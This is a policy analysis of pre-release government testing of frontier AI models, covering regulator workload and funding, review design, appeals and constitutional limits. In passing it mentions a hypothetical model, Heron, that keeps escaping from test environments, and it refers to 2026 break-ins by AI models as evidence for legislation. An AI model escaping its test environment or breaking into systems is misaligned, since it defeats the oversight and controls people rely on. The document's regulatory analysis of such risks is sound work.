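Google released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), by the testing company Artificial Analysis. At that pace it would release about 30 a year. If five developers did the same, the regulator would receive 150 models a year. The average number of open reviews is the number of models per year multiplied by the length of a review in years:

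150 × (45 ÷ 365) ≈ 18

So just over 18 reviews would be open on a typical day, and more when several companies launched at once.

The number falls quickly if the law requires a full review only for new models and substantial modifications. The table is based on guesses that a full review occupies eight people for 45 days and that each person costs $300,000 a year, including office costs.

| Releases that need a full review | Full reviews a year | Open at once | Staff needed | Staff cost a year |
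|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150 | 18.5 | 148 | $44 million |
| Half | 75 | 9.2 | 74 | $22 million |
| One in five | 30 | 3.7 | 30 | $9 million |

In the last case, the other 120 releases would need only a quick automated screen. If each screen took two days, fewer than one would be open at a time on average. The definition of a substantial modification would therefore change the agency's workload fivefold, a bigger difference than most budget increases could make.

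Google's pace may not last, and some of its rivals may be slower. But a law that also covered internal deployment would add reviews of models that never go on sale.

### CAISI's staff and budget

ABC News describes CAISI as tiny. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), which asks for more money, notes that Congress last gave CAISI $10 million, out of $55 million for all of NIST's AI work. At $300,000 per person, that would pay for 33 people if CAISI spent it on nothing else. This is barely enough for the smallest workload in the table, and CAISI also has to write standards and study Chinese models.

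By May 2026 it had completed at least 40 evaluations, or roughly two a month since it signed its first testing agreements. The three workloads would require between two and a half and more than 12 a month, and a review that could block a release would need more careful work than a voluntary one.

The administration agrees that the center is short of money. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing in January that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). The president's request for fiscal 2027 would raise the center's budget from $11 million to $28 million (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). The same request would cut NIST's overall budget by 28%, excluding projects chosen by members of Congress.

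With $28 million, CAISI could staff the middle workload and have a little left for secure computers. The $20 million in the House science committee's bill would cover only the smallest workload. The Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, enough for a full review of every release, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Representative Trahan's office. Congress would still have to appropriate that money.

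Hiring testers also takes time, even with funding. Khan expects the main costs to be classified computing facilities and experts whom AI companies can pay far more, because running tests on a finished model is comparatively cheap. The Great American AI Act would let CAISI pay technical staff above the normal federal scale, but that may not help at first. When Congress gave EPA's chemical office special authority to hire up to 25 specialists, the office hired nobody under that authority in the first year because it was still completing the paperwork.

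### User fees and earlier access

A fee for each review would make the agency's income grow with its workload. Under the table's assumptions, staff for one full review would cost about $300,000, which frontier developers can easily afford. The Great American AI Act would let CAISI charge large developers and verification organizations.

Fees have to be set at a realistic level. Drug companies' fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA expected to spend on new drug reviews in 2008. Congress allowed EPA to recover up to 25% of its costs for chemicals, and the agency collected about 13% of its estimated costs, an estimate it admitted was too low. An AI regulator should charge the full cost of a review, whatever the outcome, with a discount for small developers. It would still need a basic budget from Congress, because it has to hire and train testers before the first fees arrive.

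Developers could also give testers access to a model while it is still in training. Testers could then set up their experiments early and ask for missing records before the developer is in a hurry. If they did 30 of the 45 days' work before the model was finished, the developer would wait only 15 days afterward. The agency would still need just as many people, because the amount of work would not fall. Testers would also have to repeat the important tests on the final version, since late training can change what a model will do.

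### Sorting cases by risk

Chemical law already has exemptions that allow a shorter review for substances that companies make in small amounts or release very little of. From June 2016 to May 2022, EPA decided 1,735 requests for these exemptions, more than the number of ordinary reviews it completed. EPA's backlog would have been far larger without them.

But officials can change how strict a short route is without changing the law. EPA denied one of these requests in 2018 and one in 2019. In 2021, after a change of administration, it denied 64, or 30% of those it decided. An AI regulator should publish the score that triggers full review, so that companies can predict whether a model will need one and outsiders can see when the required score changes.

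Tiered review is the most useful remedy for CAISI because it reduces the amount of work. But the regulator would need to keep some staff free for random checks of the screening, even when many models are waiting for review.

### One extension, then a restricted release

Some reviews will still be unfinished on day 45. The law could then allow one 30-day extension if a senior official signs a statement naming the unfinished test and explaining why it matters. The company would know the latest date the review could end, and the reviewer would not have to choose between a rushed approval and a weak objection. Officials might start treating day 75 as the real deadline, so they should report to Congress how often they use the extension.

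When the extension ends, the default could fall between approval and refusal, with the developer offering the model to a restricted group while the tests continue, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. Heron's maker might supply Heron to software companies that have agreed to report problems and keep records of use. The maker would earn some money, and the regulator would learn how the model behaves in real work.

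A restricted release can still do harm, as the trial supplies of thalidomide did. The law should set the criteria for who gets access, to prevent companies from favoring their biggest customers or officials from favoring their friends. It should also forbid the developer to publish the model's weights during the restricted release.

The right default depends on what testers already know and whether the developer can withdraw the model. The following rules, which no bill contains, would combine these remedies.

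| Position when time runs out | Default |
|---|---|
| The screen found no new danger, and the model stays on the company's servers | The developer may launch |
| The screen flagged a danger, and the model stays on the company's servers | One 30-day extension, then release to a restricted group |
| The developer wants to publish the weights of a model that needed a full review | The weights stay private until the regulator makes a positive finding |

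Most releases would fall in the first row, so a slow agency would not delay them. Companies in the third row would face nearly all the risk of delay, and many of them would be smaller developers that depend on publishing weights. They would need a quick way to force the regulator to decide, even if it decided against them.

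## Appeals and constitutional limits

A developer can go to court if the regulator refuses a release or never decides. If the regulator is a US federal agency, the rules for the case come from the Constitution and the Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 law on how federal agencies make decisions. These rules don't apply to testing laws in Britain or the European Union.

### From refusal to final decision

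If the regulator blocks Heron's release because the model helps novices with a listed pathogen, the Administrative Procedure Act entitles its maker to prompt notice and a brief statement of the grounds. A testing law should require full written reasons, because under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943) judges assess a decision only by the reasons the agency gave at the time. If the refusal letter discusses only the pathogen, government lawyers can't later defend the decision with an argument about hacking.

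The company would probably ask the agency to reconsider first. At the FDA, a drug company can appeal a refusal up the chain of managers, each of whom aims to answer within 30 days. Heron might be out of date after two such appeals. An AI law could instead allow only one appeal, to be decided within ten working days by an official who took no part in the review. If the dispute is scientific, that official could ask three outside experts to answer a written question, such as whether the graders scored the novices' plans correctly. The regulator would need to recruit and clear these experts in advance, since ten days isn't long enough to find them.

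Congress should state whether the company must use this internal appeal before suing. Under *Darby v. Cisneros* (1993), a company can normally skip an internal appeal and go straight to court unless a statute requires it. An agency can also make the appeal compulsory by its own rule, but only if it suspends its decision during the appeal, which would leave Heron unblocked in that period.

Courts normally hear a case only after the agency's decision is final. *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) defines a final decision as one that completes the agency's deliberations and has legal consequences. A refusal qualifies, and so would an order delaying the release for 60 days. A request for more tests probably doesn't, even if it delays the company by a month. The company can also sue if the agency unreasonably delays a decision, and it is much more likely to win if the statute sets a firm deadline. A judge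 who rules for the company will usually order the agency to make a decision, not to approve the release.

Outsiders would find it harder to challenge an approval. In 2024 the Supreme Court threw out a case against the FDA's rules on an abortion pill because the doctors who sued couldn't show that the rules had injured them. People who fear a Heron-assisted epidemic would have the same problem. A competitor that expected to lose sales would have a better chance of getting into court.

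### What a court would examine

Judges would normally ask whether the refusal was "arbitrary" or "capricious", and wouldn't test Heron again. Mark and Scher (2025) explain in *Governing AI R&D*, a legal study of licensing for AI models, that an agency fails this test if it relies on factors Congress didn't intend, ignores an important part of the problem or gives reasons that contradict its evidence. Courts defer most to an agency when it makes predictions at the limits of scientific knowledge.

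A developer whose model is refused might argue that the regulator changed the evidence it wanted after the developer applied. Two manufacturers of flavored e-cigarette liquids made this complaint in a 2025 case, after the FDA refused their applications. The Supreme Court unanimously found the refusals consistent enough with the agency's earlier guidance, though it sent one issue back to a lower court. An AI regulator will change its tests more often than the FDA does, so it should expect the same complaint. Judging each model by the methods in force when it was submitted, as suggested earlier, would answer most of it.

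Who bears the burden of proof can matter more than how much the court defers to the regulator. In the earlier example with unclear results, the trial was too small to show whether Heron raised novices' success by more than the legal limit. If the law required the company to prove with 95% certainty that the rise was below the limit, a court would probably uphold a refusal. If the regulator had to prove with the same certainty that the rise was above the limit, even a deferential judge would have to overturn the refusal.

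Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what a statute means. Before that, they accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference. If the July FRONTIER Act were law and the company argued that help from a rival's free chatbot was "publicly available", the Commerce Department could try to persuade the judge otherwise, but the judge would decide. Congress can still expressly let an agency define a term. A court would then check that the agency had stayed within its authority and reasoned sensibly.

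Some of the evidence against Heron may be classified. Courts can read such material without showing it to the company, but the company still has a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence. A federal appeals court held this in 2014 in a case brought by Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that President Obama had ordered in 2012 to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. When the Supreme Court upheld the law against TikTok in 2025, it relied only on the public record, although the government had filed classified evidence. An AI regulator should therefore try to support each refusal with evidence it can show the company, and let lawyers with security clearances see the rest.

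### Whether the model stays blocked

A lawsuit doesn't automatically suspend the decision. The company has to ask for a stay, and the judge considers the company's chance of winning, whether it faces harm that a later ruling couldn't repair, the harm to others, and the public interest.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how unpredictable this is. A California judge's injunction blocked a wider government ban, but in April 2026 an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The appeals court accepted that the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm and scheduled arguments for May 19,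 as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported. But it weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's needs during a conflict, in a passage quoted by MeriTalk. Heron's maker would lose the same argument if the court considered the pathogen a serious threat.

The effect of a stay also depends on how the law controls release. If the law lets a developer launch unless the regulator objects, suspending the objection may allow Heron to go on sale. If the law requires approval, suspending a refusal only leaves the application pending, and the developer still can't launch without approval. Even if the developer ultimately won in court, the court would usually send the case back to the regulator for a new decision.

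### Hearings after an emergency order

Officials can sometimes act before a hearing. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize spoiled poultry first and hear the owner's objections afterward. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow the same for a model that poses an imminent danger.

If the government acts before holding a hearing, it must hold one soon afterward. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a horse trainer for 15 days after a drug test on his horse. The Supreme Court accepted the immediate suspension but found the law unconstitutional because it didn't guarantee a prompt hearing afterward. In 1988 the Court accepted a wait of up to 90 days for a decision on a suspended bank official, partly because a grand jury had already indicted him. FRONTIER's provisional order would expire after 45 days, and the developer could request an expedited hearing. Those protections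 are probably enough, though Congress could remove most of the doubt by requiring a hearing within a week.

A court may also question whether the emergency is real. In August 2026, a federal judge ruled for Anthropic against the Pentagon's blacklist, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported. The judge found that officials had retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it the hearing the Constitution required before blacklisting it. The Pentagon had kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic right after the blacklisting, which was hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage. An official who suspended Heron while other agencies kept using it would have similar difficulty showing that the emergency was real.

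### Appeals under the EU AI Act

In the European Union, the Commission must normally tell a developer its reasons and allow at least ten working days for a response before it restricts a model, unless the matter is urgent. The developer then has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision. As in the United States, the restriction stays in force unless the court suspends it, and financial loss alone is rarely enough to justify a suspension. The court can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A further appeal to the Court of Justice covers only points of law.

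### Is a model, or its release, speech?

The free speech objection is the most serious, because the Supreme Court has never decided whether the First Amendment protects software or AI output. A company could argue that publishing a model is like publishing a book, and that the First Amendment was written to prevent the government from requiring a license to publish.

Two cases about encryption support that argument. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein needed a government license to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that source code, the version programmers write and read, was expression, and that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. That opinion isn't binding, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case and then never did. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs on his website. Another appeals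 court agreed that source code was protected, but added that judges should consider what the code does when deciding how far the government can regulate it.

EFF, a digital rights group that challenged the encryption controls, argues that limits on access to AI models raise the same concerns. A customer suing over the June export letter also argues that Fable and its outputs are informational material, according to the Harvard Law Review.

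Mark and Scher reply that weights are instructions to a machine. They argue that engineers discuss training algorithms with each other, but nobody communicates an idea by reciting billions of parameters. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which they say the Bernstein panel declined to protect. That overstates the ruling, since the panel expressed no opinion on object code.

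A newer case is more favorable to the government. New Jersey made it a crime to distribute code for 3D-printing guns to people who aren't licensed manufacturers (*Is Code Protected Speech?*, Richmond Journal of Law & Technology, 2026). In February 2026 an appeals court ruled that code can be speech but that the company Defense Distributed hadn't shown its code was expressive (*Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation*, Bloomberg Law, 2026). In August the company asked the Supreme Court to take the case, citing a split between appeals courts over whether code that communicates is automatically protected (Defense Distributed, 2026). Under the February ruling, an AI developer claiming speech protection would have to show what its model's weights express and to whom.

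The developer could avoid that difficulty by basing its claim on what the model writes. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that people have a right to receive information whatever its source. He cites a 1965 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made Americans send in a postcard before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. He also argues that a company edits when it chooses training data and sets guardrails, much as a newspaper does. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, likewise concludes that many chatbot outputs are protected speech. But the law professor Peter Salib, whose work Mark and Scher cite, argues that AI outputs aren't protected speech.

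### What the TikTok ruling adds

A pre-release testing requirement may be lawful even if it restricts speech. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to a rule aimed at particular content, which means the rule must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. They apply an easier test, intermediate scrutiny, when a rule is aimed at something else and affects speech only incidentally.

In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that would shut down TikTok in the United States, where about 170 million people used it, unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the law restricted speech. They applied the test that is easier for the government to pass because Congress was worried about China collecting users' data, which had nothing to do with what people said on the app. They also gave weight to the government's predictions about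 national security. Barthold thinks the ruling looks worse now than when it was issued, but it is still binding precedent.

A regulator that blocked Heron because it kept escaping from test environments could use similar reasoning. Blocking it for explaining how to grow a pathogen would be harder to defend as neutral, because the danger lies in the content of its answers. Mark and Scher concede that a court might apply strict scrutiny to such tests. They think the rule could survive, citing a 2010 decision that upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods. But that decision concerned people who worked directly with known terrorists, whereas Heron would answer questions from the general public. The government would have a stronger case if it limited the rule to detailed help with listed weapons.

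### The safeguards from *Freedman v. Maryland*

A law that requires permission before speech is a prior restraint, which courts view with special suspicion. In 1965 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Ronald Freedman, who ran a Baltimore theater and had shown a film without submitting it to Maryland's censors. The Court also set conditions for censorship systems like Maryland's. The censor must approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed time, and it bears the burden of proof there. Any block before the ruling must be brief, and the court must decide promptly. In a 1971 case about obscene imports, the Supreme Court gave customs officials 14 days to start a case and judges 60 days to finish it.

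If those conditions applied in full, most proposed gates would fail. A regulator couldn't refuse Heron after 45 days and wait for the company to sue. The law would have to work more like the court-ordered blocks that Anthropic proposed.

Courts may not require that much. In a 1990 case about licenses for adult businesses, three justices said the government didn't have to go to court, partly because a business that needs a license to operate has a strong incentive to sue. Heron's maker has the same incentive. In a 2002 case about permits for events in Chicago's parks, the Court held that none of the *Freedman* procedures apply to a permit system that ignores content.

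In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), Mark and Scher conclude that approval regulation is constitutionally sound if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and if the government must justify each refusal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the research, calls it a starting point. Their conclusion is reasonable for models that stay on a company's servers, but less certain for publicly released weights, which look more like a publication. Unfortunately, remedies applied after release also work worst for publicly released weights.

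### How specific Congress must be

Opponents may also say that Congress can't let an agency decide which models the public may use. The Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress, so a statute has to guide the agency with an "intelligible principle". Courts rarely find that a statute lacks one. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service, although Congress had not capped how much the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could raise for it. The law was specific enough because it made clear the general policy and the limits of the agency's power. A law that lets an agency block a model's release over listed dangers should meet that standard. The Court also allowed a private company to calculate the fund's needs because the FCC made the final decision. That supports letting licensed verifiers test models while officials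 decide whether to allow their release.

The major questions doctrine is a bigger obstacle, mainly for officials who act without a new law. It requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency can decide a matter of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court used it in 2022 to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from pushing power companies away from coal, and in 2023 against President Biden's cancellation of student debt. Mark and Scher have no doubt it would apply to licensing AI models, and they find no existing agency with the necessary authority.

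A statute that forbids release before review would supply that authority, but officials could still face legal trouble if they used a narrower power beyond its scope. The Great American AI Act would let CAISI write rules on audits, but Bullock doubts that courts would let CAISI use those rules to punish a company for inadequate precautions. He recommends writing a clear enforcement power into the statute. Similarly, a regulator with power only over releases would take a legal risk if it used a release condition to cap a company's research computing. The SAFE AI Act's clause on the pace of development would at least give CAISI explicit authority to impose something like that cap.

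An agency with clear authority can still take months to issue a rule. According to Mark and Scher, White House review of a proposed rule can take up to 90 days, public comment 30 to 60 days or more, and a second White House review up to 90 days. Approval to collect information from companies is a separate process that they say takes up to 208 days, though the steps they list add up to 268. They want Congress to exempt the AI regulator from most of these requirements. A better compromise would let urgent test rules take effect at once and require public comment within the next few months, since comments can reveal mistakes before the rules are challenged in court.

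### Fines and the right to a jury

The FRONTIER Act's fines of up to $1 million a day raise a separate problem under the Seventh Amendment. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the amendment gives defendants a right to a jury when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks fines for fraud, so the agency couldn't impose them in its own hearings.

On June 4, 2026, the Court allowed an agency to issue nonbinding penalty orders instead. The FCC had ordered phone companies to pay for mishandling customers' location data, including about $57 million from AT&T. The Court upheld the system by eight votes to one because a company could refuse to pay, and the Justice Department would then have to prove the whole case again before a jury. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) notes that the unpaid order collected no interest and that the FCC couldn't hold it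 against the company in other proceedings. The justices relied partly on an explicit right to a jury in the statute, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit*.

An AI regulator could copy this system, but it couldn't safely delay a developer's next model over an unpaid fine, because that would pressure the company to give up its right to a jury trial. The Justice Department could also decline to bring the case, unless Congress let the regulator sue on its own. The regulator would therefore collect fines slowly, and a developer might have replaced the model before it paid anything. Blocking a release would avoid this delay, because an order to stop isn't a fine and historically needed no jury.

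### Compelled access and inspection

The Fourth Amendment limits surprise inspections. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner objects. Courts make exceptions for industries with a long history of close regulation, such as liquor and guns, but AI has no such history. When the government demands documents, a company must normally be able to object to a neutral decision-maker before it can be punished for refusing. The SAFE AI Act's use of in-house evaluators would be easier to defend in court if the law defined where they could go and what they could copy.

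Requiring a company to publish information can also raise a free speech objection. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes California as an early test case. Elon Musk's xAI is challenging a state law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports the law, arguing that the public needs to know more about these systems. A confidential safety case is probably easier to defend than a public one, because the government isn't making the company speak to its customers.

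### A regulator the president can fire

Congress can no longer count on making the regulator independent of the president. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may fire members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, overruling a 1935 precedent. The same day, the Court upheld job protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the Fed's distinct history, but a new AI commission could hardly claim a similar one.

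The ruling makes little difference to the FRONTIER, SAFE AI and MONITOR acts, which would put the regulator in the Commerce Department anyway. But it weakens the alternative of an independent commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could still require Senate approval of members, a minimum number of members present for decisions, or a supermajority vote. Those rules can backfire when a commission decides whether models may be released, because a president could fire enough members to prevent it from voting. The default rule would then determine the outcome of every review.

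Courts offer some protection after a decision is made. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's official reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that the reason was contrived. Heron's maker could win on the same ground if it had emails showing that the White House ordered the refusal as punishment. A release that the White House ordered as a favor would be much harder to challenge.

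### Drafting choices that lower the legal risk

Congress can word a law making a model's release conditional on government testing so that the Supreme Court is more likely to uphold it, but no wording can guarantee that. Most of the clauses that would help also have drawbacks.

| Clause | Challenge it weakens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A closed list of dangers, with a standard for each | Delegation and vague licensing | Congress must act when a new danger appears |
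| An explicit power to delay, restrict or refuse a release | Major questions | Opponents can see exactly what they are voting on |
| An exemption for research papers and ordinary source code | Free speech | Some dangerous methods will stay public |
| A duty to defend a refusal in court within 14 days of a challenge | Prior restraint | Testers will spend time preparing evidence |
| Fines that the government can collect only after a jury trial | The right to a jury | Companies may pay years later |
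| One appeals court, with a 60-day target for rulings | Prior restraint and delay | Judges get little time for difficult science |

Congress should also hold hearings and put its findings in the statute, including findings on the 2026 break-ins by AI models. Judges are more likely to accept a restriction when they can see the evidence behind it. The TikTok law sent all challenges to one appeals court, and the case still took about eight months from filing to the Supreme Court's decision.

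A fallback clause would limit the damage if a court struck down part of the law. A 1985 deficit law gave one official the power to determine spending cuts, but provided that Congress would vote on the cuts if a court struck down that power. The Supreme Court struck it down the next year, and the fallback took effect. An AI law could similarly provide that, if a court strikes down the approval requirement for published weights, developers must still give the regulator the model 45 days before publishing, and the regulator may ask a judge to block publication.
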